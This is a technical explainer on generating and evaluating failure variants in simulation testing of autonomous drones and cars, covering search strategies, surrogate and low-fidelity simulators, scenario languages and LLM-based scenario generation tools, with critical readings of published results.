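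Drones usually check new position readings against estimates based on their other sensors. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) examines position errors that pass such checks. In simulation, these errors cut the share of successful missions from about 98 percent to 28 or 29 percent and raised the median collision rate from 2 percent to between 70 and 72 percent. The errors were designed to cause harm, so the figures show what could happen in an attack, not how often an ordinary fault would cause a crash.

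For a fault like this, the engineer needs to record both when it starts and when the software detects it. Suppose a position error begins in the canyon at 87 seconds, eight seconds before the gust. If the software detects the error immediately, it has eight seconds to switch to a backup before the gust arrives. If it doesn't detect the error until 96 seconds, the drone will have steered by the wrong position for nine seconds and the software will have to switch during the gust, so starting the fault earlier gives the drone no extra time to prepare.

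## Choosing which variant to run next

An engineer who can alter the gust, the outage and the person's path still has to decide which change to simulate first. Suppose four factors might matter in the canyon: the peak of the gust, the start of the outage, the moment the person turns and their walking speed. Ten values of each give $10^4 = 10{,}000$ combinations. At two minutes per flight, running every combination once takes 14 days. Running each one ten times, because results can vary between runs, takes 139 days, and a fifth factor with ten values would raise that to almost four years.

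Two minutes is a realistic time for one simulation. In *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), each detailed simulation took about 30 seconds for a pedestrian crossing the road and up to 6 minutes for a motorway lane change. Doubling the number of computers only halves the total time, while each new factor multiplies it by ten. Recent drone-testing contests allowed entrants just 100 or 200 simulated flights per mission.

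### Four aims and four different tests

Suppose the engineer has run the seed scenario, in which the drone lost the person, and a variant without the gust, in which it kept them in view. The best third run depends on the engineer's aim.

| Aim | Next test | What the engineer would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the cause | The original gust without the satellite outage | Whether the gust is enough without the outage |
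| Locate the boundary | A gust that peaks at 7 m/s | Which half of the range from 4 to 10 m/s contains the boundary |
| Find a new failure | An outage that starts at 87 s | Whether the larger position error brings the drone too close to a branch |
| Cover untested conditions | The same flight at dusk | Whether the tracker copes with poor light |

A test program has to divide its runs among these aims. If it is scored by the number of failures it finds, it can do well by testing gusts of 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 m/s, all of which make the drone lose the person in the same way. *Dynasto* (2026) therefore aims for varied, plausible failures, not just many of them. After a single failed test, isolating the cause first usually makes sense, because the engineer then knows which factor's boundary to locate.

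### Sweeps and evolutionary search

The simplest plan is to sweep one factor at a time, keeping the others at their values in the seed scenario. Four factors with ten values each, counting the seed scenario's own, need only 37 runs. The runs can all happen at once because none depends on another's result. But sweeps miss failures that occur only when two factors change together.

Evolutionary search changes several factors at once and uses the safety margin as a guide. Sorokin and colleagues used a standard version:

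1. Spread 10 to 20 scenarios over the allowed ranges and simulate them.
2. Score each one by its safety margin, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian.
3. Pick pairs of parents, favouring dangerous scenarios but keeping some variety.
4. Mix the settings of each pair to make new scenarios, and change some settings slightly at random.
5. Simulate the new scenarios, keep the most promising, and return to step 3 until the time runs out.

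In the canyon example, combining a parent scenario that has a 12 m/s gust with another that has an outage at 87 seconds could produce a test with both. If that test fails, the engineer still has to run each change alone. Like adaptive stress testing, the method also needs a margin that shrinks gradually as failure approaches, because a pass or fail result alone doesn't show which changes bring a test closer to failure.

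### A search based on real crashes

A search can instead follow one scenario and alter it step by step. Zhou (2025) tried this on Baidu's Apollo in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*. Zhou took 143 two-car crashes from a Chinese database and built a scenario from the most common type, the rear-end collision. The scenario varies the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and how hard the front car brakes, giving 60,480 possible combinations.

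The search shifts one factor by a random amount, moves to a nearby untested setting and simulates it. If the lowest time to collision falls, the search continues from there. If it rises by $\Delta$, the search still accepts the new setting with probability

$$P = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where $T$ starts high and gradually falls. With a rise of 0.5 seconds, the probability is 61 percent when $T$ is 1 but under 1 percent when $T$ is 0.1. Accepting some safer settings early on keeps the search from getting stuck around the first crash. The program also favours the kinds of change that have worked best so far.

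Zhou gave each of four methods 11,000 tests:

| Method | Tests that ended in a crash | Coverage of crash settings |
|---|---|---|
| Full adaptive search | 23.0% | 96.8% |
| Same search without the step that looks for untested settings | 13.6% | 78.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 13.5% | 77.3% |
| Random testing | 4.4% | 25.1% |

All three searches clearly beat random testing, but the size of the full method's lead is uncertain. With equal numbers of tests, the two columns should rise in proportion, yet the full method beats the genetic algorithm by 71 percent in one and 25 percent in the other. Zhou defines coverage as a share of what the four methods found between them, so the four coverage figures should add up to at least 100 percent. For risk-free settings, they add up to only 56 percent.

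Zhou also ran each setting only once, although the front car's braking varied randomly. The ranges came from real crashes, but the search did not start from a particular failed run, so the results are indirect evidence about variants of a failed test.

### One round with a surrogate model

Surrogate models learn from completed runs to make predictions, and some also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Suppose such a model gives these predictions for the canyon drone's smallest clearance, which must be at least 1.5 metres. The values are invented, and the last column assumes prediction errors follow a normal distribution.

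| Variant | Gust peak | Outage starts | Predicted clearance | Standard deviation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 m/s | 92 s | 1.63 m | 0.05 m | 0.5% |
| B | 12 m/s | 92 s | 1.47 m | 0.06 m | 69% |
| C | 10 m/s | 87 s | 1.60 m | 0.40 m | 40% |
| D | 14 m/s | 92 s | 1.13 m | 0.15 m | 99% |
| E | 10 m/s | 90 s | 1.70 m | 0.30 m | 25% |

D is almost certain to produce a failure, but it would probably repeat a known result, since the drone already came too close at 13 m/s. B would help locate the gust boundary. C's outcome is the hardest to predict because its chance of failure is closest to one half, and it tests the little-explored effect of an earlier outage.

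Suppose the engineer runs C and the clearance is 0.90 metres, which is 0.70 less than predicted. The surrogate now has to revise its predictions for similar variants. If its errors for C and E have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.8, the new prediction for E is

$$\mu_E' = \mu_E + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_E}{\sigma_C}\,(y_C - \mu_C) = 1.70 + 0.8 \times \frac{0.30}{0.40} \times (0.90 - 1.60) = 1.28 \text{ metres}$$

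where $\mu$ is a predicted clearance, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $y_C$ is the measured result. The standard deviation for E shrinks to $\sigma_E\sqrt{1-\rho^2} = 0.18$ metres. E's chance of failure therefore rises from 25 to 89 percent before anyone has simulated it. The engineer can then compare the remaining variants again and choose the next run.

Bayesian optimisation repeats rounds like this one, usually to find the lowest margin. It works well if similar settings give similar results. If the flight software switches to a different mode at 7 m/s, a run just below that speed may be a poor guide to one just above it.

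### A drone surrogate that reuses one flight

Collecting training data can take more work than the search itself. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder tried to avoid collecting new data for every mission by training a neural network on 2,716 simulations of a drone flying one straight route past two box-shaped obstacles. For a new mission, they rotated and shifted part of the route until it lined up with the training route, so the network could predict clearances there too.

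A generator proposes random obstacle layouts that follow fixed rules, and the network keeps those with the lowest predicted clearance. To make the set more varied, the program then replaces some of these with other layouts that should also bring the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. Only the final set goes to the full simulator.

The 42 percent hit rate mentioned earlier means that 375 of 900 simulated flights, spread over three missions, came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. The baseline of about 10 percent comes from running the same generator without the network, which produced 265 close flights out of 2,716. The network was trained on those 2,716 flights, which are not counted in the 900. Together, the two sets contain 640 close flights out of 3,616, or 18 percent, so the network is worth training only if engineers reuse it often. The comparison is also uneven because the baseline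 flights followed the original route rather than the three test missions.

Reuse made the predictions less accurate. The typical error was 0.50 metres on the original route, 0.71 metres on a mission that crossed the obstacle area once, and 1.46 metres, just under the 1.5-metre limit, on one that crossed it three times. The method produced the most varied obstacles of the four entrants compared under the 2026 contest rules, but its flight paths were among the least varied because different layouts often made the drone do much the same thing.

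### Cheap simulators as a filter

An engineer can also use a simpler simulator, rather than a learned model, to choose which tests to run in detail. Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, built one for PX4's obstacle avoidance. It runs the real path planner on simple depth images, but replaces the flight controller and physics with a rule that moves the drone towards the planner's next point at up to 3 metres per second. This makes it about ten times faster than the full simulator, which then checks the tests that look dangerous.

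Their test generator won two drone-testing contests in 2025, though the paper doesn't report how often the low-compute predictions were right. In the canyon, a simulator like this could help screen different tree layouts, but not gusts, because it doesn't model the drone's physics and so can't show how wind would affect it.

Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a detailed simulator and a simpler one that needs less compute, to measure how much the simpler one misses. The simpler simulator gave the driving software the exact positions of other road users and simplified the car's motion. The pass/fail results matched in 78.5 percent of cases for Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX, a motion planner. In most of the disagreements, the failure appeared only in the detailed simulator.

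Their tool, SimFusion, learns to predict when the two simulators will agree. It uses the less compute-intensive one if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80 percent, and the detailed one otherwise. They compared it with a surrogate that skips the simulation when its predicted range of likely results is entirely on one side of the pass mark. The table gives the average number of failures per search, all confirmed in the detailed simulator.

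| Scenario and time allowed | Cheap only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change, 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

The simpler simulator ran about twice as many cut-in tests as the detailed one but found no real failures. In the pedestrian tests, the surrogate found many failures, but they fell into only 11 percent of the groups Sorokin and colleagues used to classify failures, compared with 94 percent for SimFusion.

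Sorokin and colleagues attribute SimFusion's success to its predictions of when the two simulators will agree. However, it found only 17 percent more failures than a version that picked a simulator at random for Autoware Mini, and 22 percent more for FrenetiX. Most of its lead over detailed simulation alone therefore seems to come from mixing the two simulators. SimFusion also missed some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of tests that had passed in the less detailed simulator, 20 percent of the pedestrian tests and 16 percent of the lane-change tests failed in the detailed one.

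### Planning through the simulation

All the methods so far simulate each test from the beginning, even if a variant matches an earlier run for the first minute. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, avoid this repetition by borrowing a method that robots use to plan routes. Their program builds a tree of tests, in which each branch is a small change to an earlier one:

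1. Simulate a starting test and record what the car senses at every moment.
2. Choose a test from the tree to change. In 80 percent of rounds this is the one closest to failure. In the rest, it is the one most similar to a randomly drawn layout, which leads the search into new areas.
3. Move some of the obstacles.
4. Find the first moment when the car would sense the difference, go back to it and simulate only what follows.
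5. Add the result to the tree and repeat until the car crashes.

In the canyon, a variant that changes only the gust matches the seed scenario for the first 95 seconds. If the flight lasts 120 seconds, the computer has to simulate only the last 25. As with a shortened test, the simulator must be able to restore the drone's complete state.

Elimelech and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car controlled by a neural network, on a winding track with three obstacles. The table gives the effort needed to find a crash, averaged over 20 attempts. The planning row shows a version that compares tests only by their obstacle layouts. It did about as well as the more complex version.

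| Method | Tests, short track | Tests, long track | Simulation steps, long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 84 | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 156 | 14,411 |
| Planning | 57 | 110 | 7,518 |

On the long track, planning needed 54 percent fewer tests than random sampling, and reusing old simulations made each test about 25 percent shorter, so choosing better tests saved more than reuse did. On the short track, where crashes were easier to find, the genetic algorithm did worse than random sampling. Elimelech and colleagues do not expect planning to be the best method in every case.

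The search makes small changes to an existing test, which suits work on a failed run. But it stops at the first crash, so the results show how quickly it finds a failure, not how well it finds the cause or the boundary between passing and failing. The experiment also left out sensor noise, which can mislead any search that builds on its best results.

### How a search keeps lucky results

Suppose 100 variants all have a true average clearance of 3 metres, but individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the engineer runs each variant once, the lowest result will typically be about 0.5 metres. An evolutionary search would treat that variant as the most dangerous and build new tests from it, although it is no worse than the other 99. On a rerun, its clearance would probably be close to 3 metres.

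Klikovits and Arcaini (2021), in *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the driving software Autonomoose in a scenario where another car ignores a stop sign and crosses the ego vehicle's path. They varied the other car's starting position and ran each setting 30 times. The smallest distance between the cars could differ by several metres between runs of the same setting, and no setting produced a crash every time.

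Repeating each test and averaging the results reduces the error but takes longer. At one to two minutes per run, a search with 1,000 tests takes 17 to 33 hours if each test is run once, and 83 to 167 hours if each is run five times. If the time is fixed, five runs per test mean the search can try only a fifth as many settings.

Klikovits and Arcaini therefore tried averaging each result with those of the most similar settings already tested, which needs no extra runs. They compared this with two or five repeats and with no averaging, giving each method the same total number of runs. The search without averaging had the best reported results, but when they reran the tests it selected 30 times, the advantage almost always disappeared.

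With 500 runs and small groups of scenarios, averaging over 50 similar settings found better tests than five repeats did, but this advantage disappeared when the groups were twice as large. Five repeats generally gave the most accurate estimates. Averaging over similar settings can also hide where safe results abruptly turn into failures, because it mixes results from both sides of the boundary.

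A practical compromise is to run each variant once during the search and repeat only the tests that look important. The repeats reveal which failures happened by chance, but they don't recover variants that the search dropped because they passed by chance.

### When to stop

An engineer can stop looking for the cause of a failure once every element left in the scenario has proved necessary to produce it, and can stop narrowing the range that contains the gust boundary once that range is smaller than the error in a wind forecast. A search for new failures has no clear stopping point, because finding nothing in the last 100 runs may mean only that the search is stuck.

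*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners combine requirements, performance and coverage measures, and engineering judgement. Time and money also influence how much they test.

*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a more formal rule for when to stop. Testing may end when recent runs have added little new coverage and few new kinds of failure, and the interval around the estimated failure probability is narrow enough. The user sets these thresholds, and strict ones can require many runs. For example, if a drone fails about half the time, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes about 384 runs.

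*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) presents a rule that combines two indicators and tries it on a cut-in with three factors. The search stopped after 2,750 tests, when a check against a grid of settings showed that it had reached the target score of 0.9. One indicator had already passed 0.9 several times while the grid still showed large gaps, so using it alone would have stopped the search too soon. The researchers chose the 0.9 threshold themselves, and a grid check is impractical with many factors.

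Road testing has a firmer rule in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise without a component failing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets out the formula, which works much like Kalra and Paddock's calculation but counts hazardous events instead of deaths. A car must complete 30 million kilometres without such an event to show a rate below one per 10 million kilometres, with a 5 percent risk of wrongly passing an unsafe car. The formula depends on driving that represents normal use, including its hazards, so engineers cannot simply count variants chosen for their danger as ordinary driving.

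Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that even complete coverage of a chosen set of scenarios does not reveal the remaining risk. To estimate that risk, an engineer also has to know how often each scenario occurs in use:

$$\text{probability of failure per scenario} = \int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

Here $I(x)$ is 1 if the vehicle fails in scenario $x$ and 0 if it passes, and $Op(x)$ describes how common that scenario is. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of faults would each cause a failure only, on average, once every 5,000 years. Finding and repairing many such faults would barely improve safety.

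The same could happen in the canyon. Suppose gusts exceed 12 m/s on one mission in 1,000, and one fault makes the drone lose the person on every such mission. Another fault makes it lose the person on 1 percent of all other missions. The second fault causes about ten times as many failures, but a search that keeps strengthening the gust would keep finding the first and might never find the second.

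## Turning a proposed variant into a test that runs

Suppose an engineer wants the next canyon test to be one where "the positioning signal degrades ten seconds earlier". A simulator can't run that description, which doesn't specify whether the signal weakens or disappears, or whether it also returns ten seconds earlier. Someone has to decide both, turn the decisions into settings, run the flight and label the result. A mistake along the way can produce a test that runs to the end but doesn't test the change the engineer intended.

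### From a sentence to a labelled result

For this variant, the work goes as follows:

1. Write a structured record of the change. Satellite positioning drops out completely at 82 seconds instead of 92 and returns at 102 instead of 112. Every other element, including the random seeds, stays as in the seed scenario.
2. Translate the record into the simulator's own settings and commands.
3. Check the settings. The outage has to fall within the flight, the simulator has to support this kind of fault, and a comparison with the seed scenario's settings should show no other difference.
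4. Run the flight, and save the drone's log together with the wind, the person's position and the state of the satellite signal.
5. Confirm from the log that the signal really dropped out at 82 seconds. Then apply the oracle, compare any failure with the original one, and label the run as the same failure, a different failure, a pass or an invalid test.

Some values in the record come from the request and others are guesses. *AURORA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns written requests into simulations of a drone and road traffic, and marks every value as explicit, inferred or default. Here the start at 82 seconds is explicit and the return at 102 seconds is inferred, so the engineer knows to check the return.

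Step 2 can fail unnoticed. The PX4 manual page *System Failure Injection* describes a command that takes a component and a failure type, such as `failure gps off`. The feature is disabled by default. In version 1.14, many failure types also lacked broad support, and PX4 returned an "unsupported" message for those commands. If the test script ignores that message, the drone flies with perfect positioning. It may well keep the person in view, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that an earlier outage is harmless. Step 5 guards against this.

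### OpenSCENARIO and Scenic

For road traffic, engineers can write the record in a standard language. The best known is OpenSCENARIO, from ASAM (2026), an association that sets standards for vehicle development. Its older version is an XML format that lists events and the conditions that trigger them, and a scenario typically takes 150 to 300 lines. The newer version is a dedicated language in which the same scenario takes 20 to 50 lines, according to *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026).

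*OSC2Runner* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) includes a complete script in the newer language, in which a lorry overtakes the ego vehicle, cuts in and slows down. The script sets a length called `lag` to 5 metres, and the lorry changes lanes once it is `lag * 2` ahead. The script also uses `lag` to set how far behind the lorry starts and how close it must be before the ego vehicle swerves. Reducing `lag` to 4 metres would make the lorry cut in at 8 metres instead of 10, but it would also change the other two distances, so the result would not be a clean counterfactual variant. An engineer who wants only a tighter cut-in should change the `lag * 2` condition instead.

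A script like this needs a compiler before CARLA can run it. The compiler checks that every name and unit makes sense, then builds a tree of instructions that determines what each vehicle does at every time step. Gamage and Gamage report that older tools can't read the finished version of the language, and that adapting them makes events fire late and vehicles jump to their commanded speeds. Such errors could easily spoil a comparison between variants, since a delay of 0.35 seconds separated a pass from a crash in the earlier cut-in example.

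Scenic, the other widely used language, lets an engineer give a range or a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. One Scenic program can then describe many scenes, and each run draws one at random. This suits random testing, but a counterfactual variant has to start from the values that produced the failure. The engineer should save those values and change only the chosen one, because running the program again would redraw the rest.

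### What these languages leave out for drones

Both languages were developed mainly for roads. The lorry script places vehicles by lane and distance along the road, but a person walking under pine trees isn't in a lane. In the AutonomyLens paper, Agrawal and colleagues argue that existing languages also make it hard to describe wind, poor satellite reception, animals and changing mission rules.

ASAM lets users add their own actors and actions to OpenSCENARIO, which partly fills this gap. An engineer could define a gust with a start time, a peak and a direction. But someone would then have to write code for each simulator to produce that gust, and two simulators might produce different gusts from the same definition.

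Even for cars, a scenario file is only part of a test. ASAM warns that the standard does not completely specify the simulator, the system under test or the test case. Two runs with identical files can differ because someone updated the driving software in between, so the record of a variant also has to include the software versions.

### AutonomyLens

AutonomyLens proposes a way to close this gap for drones. Its scenario record describes the mission's objective, the environment, the moving actors, and the "stressors" that make the mission hard, such as gusts, foliage and a weak satellite signal. The record doesn't depend on any particular simulator. A language model translates it into the settings and commands of whichever simulator the team uses, and also manages the run, including its random seeds and the timing of events.

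Each run produces a Scenario Trace, which puts the drone's log and the state of the surroundings on one timeline. For the canyon flight, an engineer could read off the gust speed, the satellite signal and the person's position at 97 seconds, when the drone lost the person. An ordinary flight log would contain only the drone's own estimates. A language model then uses the trace to suggest explanations and follow-up tests, and the design requires it to cite the times and signals behind each suggestion.

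The paper is a four-page description of an early design, with no measured results. It says that automatically running and analyzing tests could cut validation effort by 50 to 80 percent, but that figure comes from initial interviews with practitioners. Nobody has shown that the translation works reliably, or that the follow-up tests are more useful than ones an engineer would write.

### Four agents for drone tests

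*LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, describes a system that has had some testing. It divides the work among four agents, each of which prompts a language model to do one job. The first agent writes a scenario in words, drawing on a collection of 205 past drone incidents. After a person reviews the scenario, a second agent writes the drone's mission and a third writes the simulator's settings. The fourth analyses the flight log.

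The two scripts must pass a check against fixed rules before any flight. For example, the altitude must not exceed 400 feet, and the wind must be between 0 and 50 mph. If a script breaks a rule, the agent receives the error and tries again.

The agents produced 25 scenarios for five kinds of mission, and all the scripts passed the checks. Passing meant that a script had the right fields and permitted values. It did not mean that a drone had flown it, since most of the missions were for hypothetical drones that existed only as a file format. Duvvuru and colleagues describe flights for only one scenario, city surveillance in a 15 m/s wind, which ran on both PX4 and ArduPilot.

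Some scenarios required more than the simulators could do. One river rescue needed a drowning person who moved realistically in the water, which AirSim and similar tools don't support. Three drone developers who tried the scenario-writing agent liked the detail but said current simulators could not run such complex scenarios directly. If an agent replaces the drowning person with a floating object without reporting the change, the script will run, but it will test an easier search.

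The log-reading agent detected the fault in all seven logs that Duvvuru and colleagues gave it, each with a different failed sensor. Every log contained a fault, so the test could not reveal false alarms. At least one fault was easy to find, because the agent based its diagnosis on "airspeed off" warnings in the log. Finding a broken sensor is also easier than working out whether it caused the drone to lose track of someone.

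These agents write new scenarios from a general goal, so the results are only indirect evidence about variants of a failed test.

### Runs that finish without doing what the user asked

Wu and colleagues measured how often a simulation runs properly but leaves out part of the request. They gave 50 requests to five language models. In a typical request, a van closes in on the ego vehicle from behind while a drone tracks the van and sends a warning once it comes within 20 metres.

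When the models wrote simulator code directly, between 42 and 82 percent of the simulations finished. When they instead filled in a structured record and a fixed program ran it, every simulation finished. But in 34 to 58 percent of those runs, something the user had asked for did not happen, such as a drone catching up with its target or a message arriving. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate, 58 percent. Its records matched the requests on every point the researchers checked, but the vehicles' movements didn't produce the events the records described. Five of the 50 requests were impossible by design, which explains only a small part of these failures.

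AURORA checks for such misses and tries to repair them by adjusting a few related values and running the simulation again. This raised the share of runs that met every monitored condition to between 64 and 84 percent. However, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some repairs work by loosening the condition.

Automatic repair is risky for a counterfactual variant because it can add a second difference from the seed scenario. For example, if the person never reaches the pines in one variant, the tool might fix this by making them walk faster. The engineer should then either reject the repair or make the same change to the seed scenario and rerun it.

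Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, found a similar problem in drone missions written by a language model. Some programs were valid code but flew the drone through an obstacle or kept searching after it had found its target. Only 17 of 50 attempts (34 percent) succeeded at first. With up to three rewrites, checking only the code raised the success rate to 44 percent, checking only the flown path raised it to 56 percent, and checking both raised it to 88 percent. Code checks catch commands that don't exist, while path checks catch collisions and missed areas. However, a language model judged the paths by reading a list of positions, and an ordinary calculation would be more trustworthy for measurements such as clearance from a tree.

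### Scenarios from crash records

Language models can also turn real crash reports into seed scenarios. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, note that models often make syntax or logic errors when they write scenario code directly. In their system, the model reads the text and sketch of a US crash report and fills in a short form covering the weather, the road, the vehicles and the traffic rule that someone broke. Fixed templates turn the form into a Scenic program. Checked against forms that people had prepared, the model's forms were fully correct on weather and road layout, and 97 to 98 percent correct on the broken rule and the vehicles' movements.

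The templates lose some of the detail that the model extracts. They set every daytime crash at noon and every night-time crash at 10 pm, and they fill gaps in the report with default values. If a low sun blinded the driver, a test set at noon would leave out the cause of the crash.

Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, started with 2,295 US reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. Only 235 had both a readable description and movements that their simulator could easily reproduce. They sorted these reports into 20 groups and had a language model write one scenario for each group. Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched their group's road type, vehicle movements and presence or absence of roadworks.

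But the model also rewrote the stories to suit the simulator. Apart from ordinary driving, the simulator's other cars could only brake suddenly, or speed up and then brake, and several of the rewritten crashes feature a car that does one of these. One group of reports contained no useful account of the crash, so the model made one up. These scenarios are plausible tests inspired by real crashes, but a failure in one shouldn't count as reproducing a real failure. Surrealist rebuilds a flight from its log, which at least gives the engineer an original path to compare with.

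### How Bug2Scenario makes variants of a failure

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on variants of a failed test. Its tool starts with one simulated failure and tries to produce different scenarios that fail for the same reason. After a software update, developers can run the whole set to check that they have repaired the fault and not just the original scene. The variants are meant to keep the cause of the failure, whereas other tests remove a cause to see whether the failure goes away. A variant may also change several elements at once, so a pass does not show which change mattered.

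The failures came from DriveFuzz, a tool that randomly alters driving scenarios, running Autoware in CARLA. Bug2Scenario handles each one in six steps:

1. Collect the evidence: the scenario, the failure rule it triggered, and the movements of the ego vehicle and other actors just before the failure.
2. Ask a language model to explain the failure and write down a "root-cause pattern". This lists the actors involved, how they interacted, the visible result and the conditions that variants must keep.
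3. Ask the model for changes to the other actors, the route, puddles or the weather that respect those conditions. The model describes the changes in general terms.
4. Use fixed rules to convert each description into coordinates and a scenario file.
5. Check that the file has the right format, that the actors stand in sensible places and that the route is possible, then run it.
6. Have people review the video and logs, and label the variant as strictly keeping the original mechanism, partly keeping it (a "boundary" case), or not keeping it.

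The model therefore never sets a coordinate or decides whether a test succeeded. *PlannerForge* (2026) describes a similar division, in which a language model interprets the request and fixed tools build the map and the traffic. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason to keep numbers away from the model. It found that language models tend to choose round values, such as 50 when 51.7 would be a better test. "Ten seconds earlier" is the same kind of round number. The paper's tool switches between a model's suggestions and small random changes.

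### From 360 valid files to 65 preserved mechanisms

Cao and colleagues selected 30 failures and had six language models each propose two variants per failure, for a total of 360. All 360 files were valid, as expected, since a fixed program wrote them. Only 178 of the runs triggered any failure rule. Another 143 showed no failure but had incomplete records. Ten runs could not place an actor in the scene, and ten froze.

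That leaves only 19 runs in which the car reached its destination without a failure. For anyone using such variants to find a boundary, a run without a failure counts as a pass only if it was complete. Counting the 143 incomplete runs as passes would make the software look much safer than the evidence allows.

To test whether the root-cause pattern helped, the researchers compared one variant per failure and model with variants from plain prompting, which gave the model a summary of the scenario and the type of failure, such as "collision", but no pattern. Both methods used the same fixed rules to produce the files, so the comparison doesn't measure how much those rules contributed.

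| Result, out of 180 variants | Bug2Scenario | Plain prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Valid file | 180 | 180 |
| Triggered any failure rule | 94 | 87 |
| Strictly kept the original mechanism | 65 | 53 |
| Strictly or partly kept it | 99 | 80 |

The gap between 65 and 53 could easily be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten ($p = 0.104$). The gap between 99 and 80 is harder to attribute to chance ($p = 0.011$). But only 94 runs triggered a failure rule, so the wider count of 99 includes some variants that did not fail. Those may be useful near misses, but they don't reproduce the failure.

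Both $p$-values may also be too favourable. The calculation treats the 180 pairs as independent, although each failure appears six times, once for each model. Two doctoral students processed and assessed the evidence, and the paper does not report how often they agreed.

The advantage varied by type of failure. For red-light failures, Bug2Scenario strictly kept the mechanism in 43 of 108 variants, compared with 32 for plain prompting. For collisions, it did so in only 8 of 72, compared with 11. These numbers are too small to show that the pattern makes collision tests worse, but there is no sign that it helps with collisions, which are the failures that matter most. Failures that broke several rules were also much harder to preserve. The strict rate was 62.5 percent when the original failure broke one rule, 25 percent when it broke two and 5.6 percent when it broke three.

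### Feedback on the hard cases

After the first round, nine of the 30 failures had no variant that strictly kept the failure's mechanism. For these nine, Cao and colleagues gave one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the results and the reviewers' comments and asked it to try again, for up to four more rounds. They stopped working on a failure as soon as it had one such variant.

| Round | Failures still open | New variants | Failures recovered |
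|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 42 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 36 | 0 |

The feedback rounds recovered three of the nine but required 132 new variants. This result doesn't show that the feedback itself was responsible, because the model wasn't compared with one that made the same number of attempts without feedback.

Longer histories did not help with the remaining six, perhaps because some of the original evidence was contradictory. One failure was labeled as a collision, a lane departure and getting stuck, but the record of the run confirmed only the collision. A model can't preserve a mechanism that nobody has properly identified, so it would make more sense to rerun such a failure and establish what happened before asking for more variants.

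### The same symptom from a different mechanism

A valid file shows that the simulator can read the test. A completed run shows that the simulator and the software kept working to the end. A repeated symptom shows that the variant triggered the same failure rule, possibly for a different reason. In the comparison, 94 Bug2Scenario variants triggered a failure rule, but at least 29 did not strictly keep the original mechanism.

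The canyon variant could mislead an engineer about why the drone failed. Suppose the drone again loses the person at 97 seconds, although the outage now starts at 82. The oracle gives the same verdict at the same moment. In the seed scenario, positioning had been out for five seconds by then, and with the accelerometer bias used earlier, the drone's position estimate was wrong by only 0.6 metres. In the variant, positioning has been out for 15 seconds and the error is 5.6 metres. The drone may have finished switching to its backup long before the gust and be pointing its camera at the wrong patch of ground. If so, a faster switch could fix the seed scenario but would not help the variant. The engineer could distinguish the two failures from the log, provided it contains the drone's true position as well as its estimate.

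A language model could easily write a convincing explanation of either failure. For the seed scenario, it might write that the gust pushed the drone off course while it had no satellite signal. That fits the log, but so does an explanation in which the pines caused the failure. Agrawal and colleagues list this as an open problem for AutonomyLens, warning that language models may rationalise failures that have several causes.

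Bug2Scenario has the same weakness. The reviewers judged each variant against a pattern that a language model had helped write, so they could accept variants that share the wrong feature if the pattern was wrong. The evaluation did not include systematically removing each supposed cause to see whether the failure disappeared. If the canyon drone still loses the person in calm air with a perfect signal, the explanation about the gust and the satellites is wrong, even if it fits the log.

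## Do variants find failures that random or hand-written tests miss?

Every variant uses simulation time that an engineer could have spent on simpler tests, such as random scenarios. Variants are worth the effort only if they reveal failures that those tests miss. Many published comparisons can't show whether they do, because they treat the competing methods unequally or count the same failure many times.

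### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the engineer gives a variant generator and a random generator 100 canyon flights each. The variant generator finds 40 failures and the random one finds 10. Whether the variant generator is four times as good depends on how the engineer ran the comparison.

Both generators need the same simulation time, including training. If the variant generator trained on 500 flights before its 100 test flights, it used 600. Both also need the same failure detector. If one run counts any contact with a branch and another counts only a crash that ends the flight, the totals aren't comparable. Because chance affects every search, the engineer should repeat the whole comparison, perhaps 20 times, and rerun each failed scenario to check that the failure recurs.

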